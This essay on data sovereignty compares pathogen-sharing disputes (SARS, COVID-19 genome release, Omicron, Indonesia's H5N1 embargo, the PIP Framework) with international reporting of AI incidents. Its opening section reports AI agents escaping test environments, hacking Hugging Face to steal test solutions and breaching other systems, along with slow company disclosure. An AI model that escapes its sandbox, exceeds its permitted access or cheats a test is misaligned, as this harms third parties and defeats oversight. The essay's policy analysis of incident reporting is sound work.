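# Data sovereignty and the international reporting of dangerous AI incidents: lessons from pathogen sharing

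## What must cross a border after an outbreak or an AI incident

Data sovereignty is a state's claim to decide how anyone may store, use or send abroad data produced on its territory or about its people. Governments make this claim for health records, payment data, maps and, increasingly, the genetic sequences of viruses found inside their borders. Many have written it into law. In *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023) counted close to a hundred rules in 40 countries by early 2023 that require companies to store certain data domestically, more than half of them introduced since 2015. They wrote for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries.

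Some information is most useful to people in another country. When a health ministry finds a new strain of influenza, neighbouring countries need to know within days. When a company finds that its AI system has broken into a computer network abroad, or that a customer has used the system to prepare an attack abroad, the people affected need to know too, and probably sooner. Claims of data sovereignty may stop these warnings, and the evidence behind them, from arriving. There are about twenty years of disputes over diseases to learn from, but the AI cases are mostly from 2026, and few people have yet had to apply the AI rules.

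### Four things that may have to travel

Sharing information about an outbreak may involve sending four things, at different times and by different routes. A government can agree to send one and refuse to send another.

The alert usually goes first. Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules on notifying serious disease events, a government notifies the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. According to WHO's *Alert and response*, the agency then assesses the risk and shares critical information with other countries. The raw evidence is a vial of the virus, packed in ice and sent to a laboratory abroad, where scientists grow it and check whether existing drugs and vaccines still work. The digital description is the virus's genetic sequence, a text file that anyone can e-mail. Scientists can use it for much of the work they would do with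 the vial. In January 2020 Chinese scientists put the genome of the virus behind COVID-19 online, and laboratories abroad began designing tests and vaccines from the file without waiting for the virus itself. The products of this work, above all vaccines, come last. They have to travel from the few countries with factories back to the country that supplied the sample, which often hasn't happened.

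Each has a counterpart after an AI incident.

| | Outbreak | AI incident | Use to the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Notice to the WHO | Incident report to an authority or an affected party | Start looking for the same trouble at home |
| Raw evidence | Virus sample | Activity logs: stored prompts, outputs and account data | Check the sender's account and find what the sender missed |
| Digital description | Genetic sequence | Technical indicators: network addresses, malicious code, stolen credentials, steps that reproduce a failure | Detect and block the threat without holding the raw evidence |
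| What people make from it | Vaccines, drugs, tests | Fixes, safeguards, access to AI models that help defenders | Protect people and systems |

In July 2026 several AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) escaped from a test that their developer, OpenAI, was running. They hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers publish AI models, to steal the solutions to the test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* outlines the incident. Hugging Face's forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. At least a week passed between the first bad behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI. For some days, Hugging Face had traces of the attack but did not know who was responsible, while OpenAI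 had the agents' records but had not yet connected them to the attack.

In this case the alert did cross a border, because OpenAI reported the hack to the AI Office, the European Union body that oversees the most powerful AI models. The Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, as Fischer and Presta (2026) recount in *AI Goes Off Script*. They object more broadly that companies decide for themselves how, when and what to report, and they give two worse examples. OpenAI waited a month before telling Australia that an agent had breached a government health-statistics portal, and Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Company discretion can therefore delay a warning even when sovereignty is not an obstacle, so a late or incomplete AI report is not in itself evidence that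 a data law got in the way.

When companies don't disclose AI incidents, people in other countries learn of them mainly from the press. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents starts from press reports because many other incidents never become public, according to its overview, *AI Incidents*. This channel is slow. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 self-driving-car incidents in a similar database.

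Raw evidence is harder to share than an alert because logs may hold customers' words, personal data and a developer's trade secrets. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the Hugging Face hack in August, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from an AI policy research centre, makes the same criticism of the voluntary investigations after several such incidents. Agreements to share logs also depend on developers keeping them, and the brief recommends that lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve.

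Technical indicators look like the most promising of the four. OpenAI later disclosed that the attack had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. Those platforms needed to know which credentials to cancel and how the intruder had got in, and had no pressing need for full transcripts of what the agents did. Such a list is short, contains little that anyone would call private, and takes seconds to send, but localization rules can still cover it. Del Giovane and colleagues report that these rules can reduce companies' ability to share "threat data", the metadata that identify particular attacks or weaknesses. Their finding comes from consultations with businesses, and cloud companies bear the cost of the rules and have reason to stress the harm. It therefore shows a plausible mechanism more than a measured effect.

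Evidence from an AI incident leads to a software patch, a filter that blocks a dangerous kind of request, a retrained model, or permission to use a powerful model for defence. A patch for a service that runs in the developer's own data centre reaches every user at once, with no manufacturing or queue. But most countries have no company that makes the models, so they depend on others for access. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) argues that most states will refuse binding rules on extreme AI risks unless the same bargain includes access to the technology. Countries that supplied viruses and then could not buy the vaccines made much the same argument.

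### What counts as an AI incident

The OECD's definition of an AI incident is the closest there is to a common one. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives it as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction" of at least one AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Four kinds of harm count: injury or damage to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so.

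That last line excludes near misses, which are often the most useful events to hear about. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, as the industrial safety literature does, and note that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. Here, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. A chatbot inventing a court case would fit the OECD's wording if somebody lost money as a result, but it would not need to be reported to a foreign government.

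Perset and colleagues also drafted a standard report form. It has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's part in the event, the identity of the sender, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The name of the AI system, the country where the incident happened and the steps to reproduce the failure are optional. A valid report could therefore leave foreign readers unable to tell whether the same product is in use in their own country. They want the form to help governments share reports, but without prejudice to privacy, intellectual property or security laws, so those laws take precedence over full reporting.

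Serious AI incidents can happen because people misuse a system or because the system does harm that nobody asked it to do. The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, also separates malicious use from malfunctions, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. It adds a category of broad social harms, which has less to do with urgent warnings. A spy agency that uses a chatbot to help it break into foreign networks is misusing it. In the attack on Hugging Face, the harmful behaviour came from the agents themselves. That case was not isolated. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) mentions agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google that escaped their test environments. The two kinds of incident can be hard to tell apart, for instance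 when a user asks an agent to probe a network and it goes much further than the user meant.

Misuse and model misbehavior produce different evidence, so the obstacles to sharing it across borders also differ. After misuse, the evidence is mostly what a customer typed, and that customer may live in a country with strict rules about such data. When a model misbehaves in a laboratory test, the evidence is mostly the developer's own records, and the obstacle is more likely to be commercial secrecy. This is only a tendency, since an agent that breaks into a foreign database may record foreign citizens' data in its logs.

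AI providers look for dangerous use of their models through misuse monitoring. Typically, a provider stores activity logs for a time, runs software over them to flag suspicious requests, and has staff read the flagged requests. Some misuse shows up only when somebody compares many accounts, because a person can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts, perhaps in several countries. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that a developer may watch its model help someone with a weapon and never learn what happened next, because the harm occurs outside the developer's systems. The people who see the damage may be on another continent, and neither they nor the developer will have the full account unless evidence passes between them.

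### Sovereignty, localization and residency

Writers on data policy use these three terms loosely. The International Association of Privacy Professionals notes in *Global push for 'digital sovereignty' risks complicating global data flows, innovation* that the related term "digital sovereignty" changes meaning with context. *Data Sovereignty & Data Localization* (2023), from Sri Lanka's government technology agency, ICTA, treats localization and residency as the same thing, whether a law imposes it or an organisation chooses it. The important difference here is whether a law requires data to stay in a country or an organisation chooses to keep it there.

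A hospital that uses a foreign company's AI model to summarise patients' letters could face three kinds of limit on its data. Data sovereignty is a state's claim to decide what happens to data. The health minister might hold, for example, that no foreign investigator may see patient records without the ministry's consent, wherever the servers are. Data localization is a legal rule that certain data must be stored or processed inside the country, or may leave only under conditions. Parliament might require health records, including any prompt that contains them, to stay on servers in the country. Data residency is a provider's promise to its customer about where data will be kept. Even without a localization law, the hospital's contract might commit the company to keeping its data in a particular region. *Data Sovereignty vs. Data Residency*, published by Oracle, which sells cloud services,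 uses "data residency" to mean the physical location itself.

The model starts to recommend dangerous doses, and the company's engineers abroad want the logs. If only the contract prevents the transfer, the hospital can waive it the same afternoon. If the law prohibits the transfer, neither the hospital nor the company can agree to it unless the statute has an exception. If the only obstacle is the minister's claim, the decision is up to the minister, and the engineers may not be able to predict it.

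Del Giovane and colleagues define localization more narrowly, as an explicit requirement to store or process data inside the country, and leave out rules that only restrict transfers. The wider definition is better here because a rule that requires an official to approve a transfer can delay an urgent warning almost as much as a ban on transfers. Such bans are common, and make up more than two thirds of the measures that Del Giovane and colleagues counted.

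Stauffacher would let each state set its own data localization rules and ask states to cooperate voluntarily on common formats for incident reports. These proposals are compatible only if localization laws do not apply to the contents of those reports.

### Why disease surveillance is the comparison

Writers on AI policy already borrow from public health. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the IHR's reporting and tracking arrangements as relevant experience for AI safety monitoring. Under the same rules, governments must report certain diseases, such as smallpox or SARS, however few the cases. Gomez and colleagues draw on this to propose a similar short list for AI: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the model), and a developer's loss of control over its system.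 A virus crosses borders with travellers, and a flaw in a widely used model is present in every country that uses it. In both cases a warning loses most of its value if it comes after the infection has spread or the stolen passwords have been used. Reporting can also harm the country or company that does it. A country that announces an outbreak can lose trade and tourists within days, and a company that reports an incident risks fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Wei and Heim warn that a voluntary scheme would fail if companies had to report to the same agency that could fine them, and GovAI suggests trying out legal protection for those who report early and candidly. The comparison has limits, partly because AI models, unlike viruses, are commercial products with customers and trade secrets. But governments have dealt with the penalty for honest reporting, and with rules meant to overcome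 it, for much longer than AI companies have.

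## Why governments delay outbreak reports

In November 2002 people in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong began to fall ill with a severe pneumonia that doctors could not identify. The WHO heard rumours and asked the health ministry in Beijing, which reported 305 cases and five deaths on 11 February 2003. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong, where other guests caught the disease and took it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. By mid-March the disease, which would kill nearly 800 people, had been named severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). Officials understated the number of cases in Beijing until a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists in April that the city had far more. On 20 April the health minister and the mayor of Beijing lost their posts.

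China broke no international rule by staying silent for the first three months of the SARS outbreak, because the IHR then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever, according to Phelan and Gostin's *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (2025). Domestic political control explains the silence better than data sovereignty does. Chinese rules from 1996 made an outbreak of infectious disease a state secret until the health ministry announced it, and SARS arrived during a change of national leadership. Officials probably also feared for trade and tourism, though that motive is hard to separate from the others. The secrecy rule was a kind of claim over data, but it restricted Chinese doctors and journalists before it affected any foreigner, and Beijing did not argue that other countries had no right to the information or ask for anything in exchange.

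### What the 2005 rules require

Governments rewrote the IHR in 2005, and the new version took effect in June 2007. It applies to any event that might spread disease internationally, whatever the cause. Each country must keep an office, its National IHR Focal Point, that the WHO can reach at any hour.

Officials use the flow chart in Annex 2 to decide whether to notify. They must notify even a single case of smallpox, polio, SARS or human influenza of a new subtype. (Gomez and colleagues propose a similar list for AI.) For any other worrying event, officials ask whether its health impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread across borders, and whether it could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify. The prospect of a travel ban, which tempts a ministry to keep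 quiet, therefore counts towards the duty to notify.

Under Article 6, in the wording that the Council of the EU reproduces, a state must notify "within 24 hours of assessment of public health information". The clock starts when officials have assessed the event, so a ministry that is still assessing is not yet late. Annex 1 asks countries to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but that is more a standard for a country's health system than a deadline for a particular outbreak. A WHO (2023) compilation of proposed amendments includes versions by Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand that would have written a 48-hour limit into Article 6. Even these would have started the clock only when the news reached the national focal point, which may be weeks after it reached a hospital. The amendments adopted in 2024 leave the limit out.

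The bigger change after SARS was that the WHO no longer had to rely on a government for news of its own outbreaks. Article 9 lets the WHO act on reports from other sources, such as doctors, scientists and journalists, and asks countries to tell the agency about infected travellers they detect from elsewhere. Article 10 then requires the WHO to ask the government concerned to verify the report, and the government has 24 hours to send at least a first reply. If it refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, the WHO can share what it knows with other governments in confidence. Under Article 11, the agency may publish what a government has told it only in certain conditions, such as after the Director-General has declared an international emergency.

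### Whether information includes samples and sequences

Lawyers commonly say that the IHR require governments to share information about an outbreak but not samples of the pathogen or its genetic sequence, and they are right about samples. After the first notice, Article 6 obliges a state to keep sending detailed public health information, such as case definitions, laboratory results, the numbers of cases and deaths, and the conditions that affect the spread. A physical sample is not information, so this duty does not cover it. Article 46 asks governments to ease the transport of specimens for verification and response, but does not oblige them to hand any over. Rourke, Eccleston-Turner and Switzer (2022), in *Sovereignty, sanctions, and data sharing under international law*, consider it clear that the duty excludes samples.

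It is less clear whether governments must share genetic sequences. Rourke and colleagues note that some people read "public health information" to include them, and that the text does not settle the question. The argument for including them is fairly strong, because a sequence is a laboratory result in the ordinary sense of the words. For a new virus it may be the most useful one, since foreign laboratories need it to design a test. But the original drafters did not mention sequences, and Phelan and Gostin list access to samples and sequence data among the subjects missing entirely from the 2024 amendments. A government that reported "a new coronavirus" and withheld the genome would be acting against the purpose of the rules, but it could make a respectable case that it had followed their wording.

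### Have reports become faster?

The best-known attempt to measure this is a 2010 paper by Emily Chan and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They took every outbreak in the WHO's public bulletins from 1996 to 2009, estimated when each began, and measured how long it took for anyone to discover it and for anyone to report it publicly. Both delays shrank: in their statistical model, the chance that an undiscovered outbreak would be discovered on a given day rose by about 7.3% with each calendar year, and the chance that an unreported one would be reported publicly rose by 6.2%. The Western Pacific, which includes China, was the only region with a statistically significant gain in discovery.

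It is hard to credit the IHR with much of this improvement. The trend spans fourteen years, and the new rules were in force for fewer than three of them. Over the same period, much of the world gained internet access and better laboratories. The paper has no comparison group, and one would be hard to find because nearly every country joined. The bulletins also leave out any outbreak that a government hid completely. The paper therefore shows that the world heard about outbreaks sooner, but it doesn't show whether legal duties made governments more candid.

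### China's first sequences, January 2020

The WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a local health notice circulating online, not from a report by Beijing. It asked China for verification on 1 January and got a substantive answer on 3 January. This was fast by the standards of 2003 and roughly how Articles 9 and 10 should work, though a day or so late. The information China provided was less satisfactory. Phelan and Gostin argue that the early description of the virus as "SARS-like" wrongly suggested that it did not spread easily between people, and that the delays and inaccuracies probably slowed the response abroad.

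A June 2020 Associated Press investigation, cited by Phelan and Gostin, found that Chinese government laboratories had sequenced the genome of SARS-CoV-2 more than a week before anyone published it. On 3 January, the National Health Commission had barred laboratories from publishing on the virus without permission. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, nevertheless let a colleague in Australia post his team's sequence online on 11 January. Government laboratories released theirs within a day or so, and the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". The Associated Press blamed the delay on tight control of information and competition between Chinese institutes.

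The virus's genetic sequence could have been made public about two weeks earlier. Documents that a US congressional committee released in 2024 showed that a researcher in Beijing had submitted a nearly complete sequence to GenBank, the American public database, on 28 December 2019. GenBank staff asked for missing technical details, got no answer, and never published it.

This case comes closest of the three to a claim over data, because a government agency decided who could send a digital file abroad. But Beijing didn't say that the genome belonged to China or ask for vaccines in return, and it released its own copies after one scientist defied the order. The delay again came from domestic political control, this time combined with scientific rivalry. The WHO also had no deadline to hold China to, because the IHR are vague about sequences.

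### Omicron and the cost of a quick report

South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021, and the WHO named it Omicron two days later. By then the United Kingdom had announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. The European Union and the United States followed within days. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at genetic sequencing. The bans also came too late to keep the variant out. Dutch health officials later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before the South African report.

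Article 43 of the IHR allows such bans to go further than the WHO recommends, but they must be based on scientific principles and evidence, and may not restrict traffic more than a reasonable alternative would. A country that interferes significantly with international traffic must send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. The WHO can then ask it to reconsider but has no further power to enforce the rule, so a country that reports an outbreak promptly has little protection from bans.

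South Africa reported Omicron without delay, and the case involved no claim over data. It is evidence about the consequences of reporting openly. Phelan and Gostin argue that travel restrictions give governments an incentive to delay the next report. This is plausible, but South Africa's conduct fits the theory badly. Britain had already stopped flights from the country in December 2020 over an earlier variant, and South African scientists still reported Omicron. In April 2022 they announced two more variants, BA.4 and BA.5. South Africa's government may never have had much choice, because the country has independent laboratories that routinely publish their findings. The same incentive could matter more where a ministry controls the laboratories, and outsiders would be least likely to learn of a delay there.

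### Sanctions for silence

In September 2021, when he opened the WHO Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence in Berlin, Germany's then health minister Jens Spahn suggested that sanctions might be the right response to countries that do not cooperate in sharing outbreak data. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's Director-General, agreed that the idea might be worth exploring. A committee that reviewed the 2009 influenza pandemic had already called the lack of enforceable sanctions the most important structural shortcoming of the International Health Regulations, and a 2021 committee on COVID-19 had listed penalties as a possible part of a future treaty.

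Rourke and colleagues replied in the journal *Science* that the plan misunderstood both the problem and the model Spahn had cited, the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO only authorises the country that wins a dispute to raise trade barriers against the loser, and small economies seldom do this because the barriers hurt them too. The WHO also could not penalise pharmaceutical companies. The scheme would therefore penalise countries that withheld samples or data but not those that hoarded vaccines. Rourke and colleagues argued that poorer countries that had struggled to buy COVID-19 vaccines would not give up one of their few bargaining chips under threat, especially since an earlier agreement on flu viruses had treated samples as something to trade.

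Their argument is convincing for samples, and probably for sequences, but it fits alerts less well. Beijing did not delay reporting the outbreaks of 2003 and 2020 to get a better deal on vaccines, and a promise of vaccines would hardly have made it report sooner. Sanctions for late alerts have more practical problems. Someone has to prove that a government knew and kept quiet, using evidence that the government itself holds. Once officials have missed the deadline, the threat of punishment also gives them a reason to keep hiding the outbreak.

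Sanctions could in principle instead target governments that break Article 43 and so penalize honest reporting. But those governments are often rich, and they would have to consent to the sanctions. Spahn himself announced restrictions on travel from South Africa less than three months after his speech in Berlin.

Some governments report outbreaks late because they lack the means to detect them, not because they choose to wait. The O'Neill Institute's *National Sovereignty Implications of a Pandemic Instrument* (2022), a summary of discussions among specialists in international agreements, concluded that rules and enforcement cannot be the main way to secure compliance when many countries lack the technical capacity, citing the IHR as a prominent example. A health ministry without a working laboratory can't report a virus it hasn't found, and fining the ministry would leave it less money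 for a laboratory.

### The 2024 amendments

After COVID-19, governments proposed more than 300 changes to the IHR. On 1 June 2024 they adopted a much smaller set, which left the duty to notify unchanged. Annex 2 now lists clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause among the events that officials must run through the flow chart. This is clearly a reference to Wuhan, although such a cluster would probably have qualified before. If a government rejects the WHO's offer to collaborate over a suspected outbreak, the agency "should" now tell other governments what it knows. The earlier text said "may". Phelan and Gostin attribute the weak wording to governments' wish to defend their sovereignty, even though they knew how much early notice mattered. Gostin sat on the expert committee that reviewed the proposals, which had recommended changing the balance of incentives between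 quick reporting and travel restrictions. Governments largely did not adopt this recommendation. Their only change to Article 43 allows the Director-General to help countries discuss a disputed measure.

Governments created a committee to oversee the IHR but gave it no power to impose sanctions. The United States and the European Union had wanted something closer to a compliance mechanism. The committee's first meeting was due to run from 31 August to 2 September 2026, and its draft terms of reference describe its work as collaboration and peer learning. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight*, objected that the draft gave governments too little control over the WHO's own staff. They write for Third World Network, which advocates for developing countries. Like them, many governments regard oversight of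 the IHR as a check on the WHO as well as on each other.

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them. In their 2026 presentation *Update from the World Health Organization*, Shideed and Barragán Montes counted 184 of 197 parties as bound. Nine were under the previous version: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, the Philippines and the United States. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia were under an even older text because they had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the time for changes to take effect. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and the Philippines said that their parliaments had to approve the amendments first, as did Germany, which had since accepted them. The refusals by Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States look political.

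The United States objected to the amendments on grounds of sovereignty, though not over data. According to HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a statement from the US health department, the changes would let the WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. The text does not support this claim. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), which sets out the amended rules, defines the agency's recommendations as "non-binding advice" and keeps an article on each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. The United States and the other countries that rejected the amendments still have to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event, under the existing Article 6.

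## Indonesia's flu samples and the agreement that followed

Unlike China in 2003 and 2020, Indonesia asked for something in return for sharing. At the end of 2006 it stopped sending foreign laboratories samples of H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but had killed most of the Indonesians who caught it. It refused to resume until richer countries changed the terms on which they used the samples.

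### From a swab to a vaccine factory

The WHO's influenza network dates from 1952. A hospital takes a swab from a patient, and the country's national influenza centre tests it and sends it to one of the WHO's collaborating centres. In 2006 these were in the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan. Scientists there try to grow live virus from the swab and compare it with earlier strains. They turn a few into vaccine viruses, modified versions that suit mass production, and give these to manufacturers free of charge. The manufacturers sell the vaccine at a commercial price.

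Between 2003 and 2007, countries sent 8,763 specimens from people and animals with known or suspected H5N1, according to WHO figures in PoultryMed's *Avian Influenza -afflicted countries have shared >700 viruses with WHO labs* (2008). Laboratories grew 734 viruses from them, chose 13 to develop for vaccines, and had eight vaccine viruses ready, which went to 292 institutions. Indonesia supplied more than half of the specimens, 171 of the viruses and one of the 13 chosen for vaccine development.

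Nobody had paid for samples before, and few people minded with seasonal flu because the market for those vaccines was in rich countries. A WHO official called this a "north-north process" in Intellectual Property Watch's *Indonesian Avian Flu Stance Reveals Potential Weakness in Global System* (2007). With H5N1, the patients were mostly in Asia, while the vaccine factories were mostly in Europe, North America, Japan and Australia.

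### Indonesia's case

Siti Fadilah Supari, Indonesia's health minister, traced her distrust to 2005. According to her memoir, which Elbe (2010) draws on in *Haggling over viruses*, she tried to buy the antiviral drug Tamiflu for Indonesian patients and found that countries without a single human case had bought up the supply. She concluded that the same would happen with a vaccine.

Officials from her ministry published their own chronology in a medical journal, summarised in *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008) by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. They said that from April 2006 foreign scientists presented analyses of Indonesian viruses at conferences without asking Indonesia, or offered Indonesians co-authorship when the paper was nearly finished. Late that year a journalist told officials that an Australian company planned a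 vaccine based on a virus Indonesia had given to the network. WHO guidance from March 2005 barred WHO reference laboratories from passing samples to outsiders without the supplying country's permission. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) reports that the WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared H5N1 viruses without the suppliers' consent.

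In February 2007 the WHO offered Indonesia a better laboratory and as much vaccine as it needed. Supari declined because she did not want charity. She wrote that Indonesia could get what it needed with respect "because we own something precious to give". She wanted the WHO to recognise that sharing a virus was each country's sovereign choice, and that countries that supplied viruses had a right to a share of the benefits.

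Less creditably, Supari accused the United States of using the samples to develop biological weapons, and some Indonesian officials told a researcher in 2008 that she was using the dispute to distract from political failures. But her complaint that the WHO had broken its own guidance was sound, and the policy was not hers alone. Sedyaningsih, Isfandari, Soendoro and colleagues (2008) defended it on grounds of sovereignty, transparency and equity in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism*. Sedyaningsih succeeded Supari as minister in 2009.

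### Sovereign rights over a virus

Indonesia based its legal argument on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty written largely to stop foreign companies from taking plants and other living material from poor countries without paying. The convention recognises each state's sovereign rights over its biological resources. Under Article 15, governments decide who gets access to genetic resources, and access requires the supplying country's informed consent in advance and terms that both sides accept. Article 2 defines genetic material to include material of "microbial or other origin" that contains functional units of heredity, which on a plain reading covers a flu virus.

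Fidler thinks that reading defeats the treaty's purpose. Governments wrote the convention to conserve things that communities had tended and understood, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and everybody wanted to eradicate it. The convention's own meetings had treated bird flu as a threat to wildlife. Fidler has the stronger case about what the drafters intended, but the text contains no exception for pathogens, and later practice has favored Indonesia's reading. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members, recalled states' sovereign right over their biological resources in its May 2007 resolution on virus sharing.

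The United States, which never joined the convention, relied instead on the IHR, telling the same Assembly that withholding flu viruses would violate them. The argument was weak because the revised IHR were not yet in force and do not cover samples. According to Fidler, an early draft would have required states to hand over "materials and samples" after a suspected deliberate release, but negotiators dropped that requirement.

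### What the gap did to surveillance

In 2007 Indonesia sent 65 specimens abroad. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) grew 13 viruses from 62 of them, compared with 158 from Indonesian specimens in the previous years. The other three went to Tokyo and yielded no viruses. According to Medindia's *Indonesia's Failure to Share Bird Flu Samples Putting World at Risk*, two of those three came from the same person. By August Indonesia had accounted for 27 of the 56 human cases the WHO had recorded worldwide that year, so foreign laboratories were getting few viruses from the country with the most human cases.

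Comparing 65 specimens with the thousands sent earlier would exaggerate the embargo's effect. Some months before the embargo, Indonesia had decided to confirm cases in its own laboratories, which removed one reason to send swabs abroad. It also kept supplying some material on its own terms. Early in 2008 it sent 15 samples from two patients, but CIDRAP's *Indonesia: recent H5N1 viruses show no mutation* reports that these were for risk assessment only, and that the WHO had to notify Indonesia before making a vaccine virus from them.

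The dispute also affected the reporting of cases. The WHO used to require a foreign laboratory to confirm each Indonesian case, so its official count did not change from late January 2007 until 16 May. The WHO then added 15 cases, 13 of them fatal, after inspecting Indonesia's national laboratory and deciding to accept its results, according to CIDRAP's *WHO confirms backlog of 15 Indonesian H5N1 cases* (2007). Indonesia had already announced these cases itself. More seriously, in June 2008 it said it would stop reporting cases promptly and give only periodic updates, according to CIDRAP's *Indonesia reports 2 new H5N1 cases, 1 fatal* (2008). If that applied to the WHO as well as to the public, it broke the IHR, which were by then in force.

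Indonesia filled part of the gap in May 2008, when it began posting genetic sequences in a new database, GISAID. Richard Webby, a flu virologist, said in CIDRAP's *Experts welcome Indonesia's vow to share H5N1 data* (2008) that sequences would let scientists follow the virus's evolution but were a poor guide to which antibodies would recognise it, which determines the choice of vaccine strain.

Critics thought the embargo was reckless. CIDRAP's *WHO: Indonesia's withholding of viruses endangers world* (2007) quotes David Heymann, a senior WHO official, as saying that Indonesia was "putting the public health security of the whole world at risk". He added that Indonesia was endangering its own people, since vaccines would not match the strains infecting them. Margaret Chan, then the WHO's Director-General, told governments that by withholding viruses "you are muffling my ears, you are blinding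 my eyes". Mike Leavitt, the US health secretary, accepted that access to vaccines was a legitimate concern but objected to linking it to the sharing of samples. He wrote that once free sharing stopped, there would be no end to the demands.

Heymann's warning was reasonable at the time. The embargo put the world at risk, but H5N1 did not start a pandemic, and no one can trace any deaths to the embargo. Leavitt's prediction was mostly wrong. Many developing countries backed Indonesia in speeches, but Elbe found that no other government formally refused to share, and that nobody withheld samples during the H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009. Some countries withheld samples without announcing it or were delayed by paperwork. China, which announced no embargo, gave the network only 22 viruses from 2003 to 2007. Vietnam was trying to send samples in 2007, but the shipping rules prevented it.

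### The PIP Framework, clause by clause

After four years of negotiations, the World Health Assembly adopted the PIP Framework in May 2011 (WHO, *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses*, 2011). The framework is a resolution and does not bind governments, but its contracts bind the companies that sign them.

Section 3 limits the Framework to H5N1 and other flu viruses that might cause a human pandemic, excluding seasonal flu and every other pathogen. Under Section 5.1, countries "should" quickly send material from all such cases, "as feasible", to a WHO laboratory of their choice. By sending it, they consent to its transfer to others under the Framework's contracts. Section 5.3 set up an electronic system that tracks each sample, which addresses Indonesia's complaint that it learned about the Australian vaccine from a journalist.

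There are two standard contracts. Standard Material Transfer Agreement 1 (SMTA 1) covers transfers inside the network, and a laboratory agrees to it by taking on its WHO role. Under SMTA 1, laboratories must actively involve scientists from the supplying country in research and credit them in publications, and they "should" not seek patents on the material. Laboratories may pass the material outside the network only to a recipient that has signed Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2 (SMTA 2) with the WHO.

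SMTA 2 is where the payment comes in. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it is produced;
- reserve at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices;
- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments;
- reserve an agreed number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices;
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms;
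- license it without royalties, to those manufacturers or to the WHO.

The 10% is negotiable between 5% and 20%. A company could meet the contract without donating anything by reserving vaccine and licensing on "mutually agreed" terms. Makers of other products, such as diagnostic tests, choose one commitment from a different list. Universities and other recipients need only consider contributing.

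Section 6.14 requires companies that use the network to pay an annual partnership contribution. Together they must cover half of the network's running costs, or about $28 million a year based on 2010 costs of about $56.5 million. Section 6.9 provided for a stockpile of 150 million doses of H5N1 vaccine, with 50 million to contain a first outbreak and 100 million for developing countries once a pandemic began. The stockpile depended on donations, which governments were only to "urge" companies to make.

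Supari got less than she asked for. Companies sign with the WHO rather than with the country that found the virus, so Indonesia has no special claim on a vaccine made from an Indonesian sample. The WHO is to share the benefits according to risk and need, with priority for developing countries, particularly those with cases. This is probably a better rule for containing a pandemic, since the country that first detects a virus may not be the one that needs the vaccine most.

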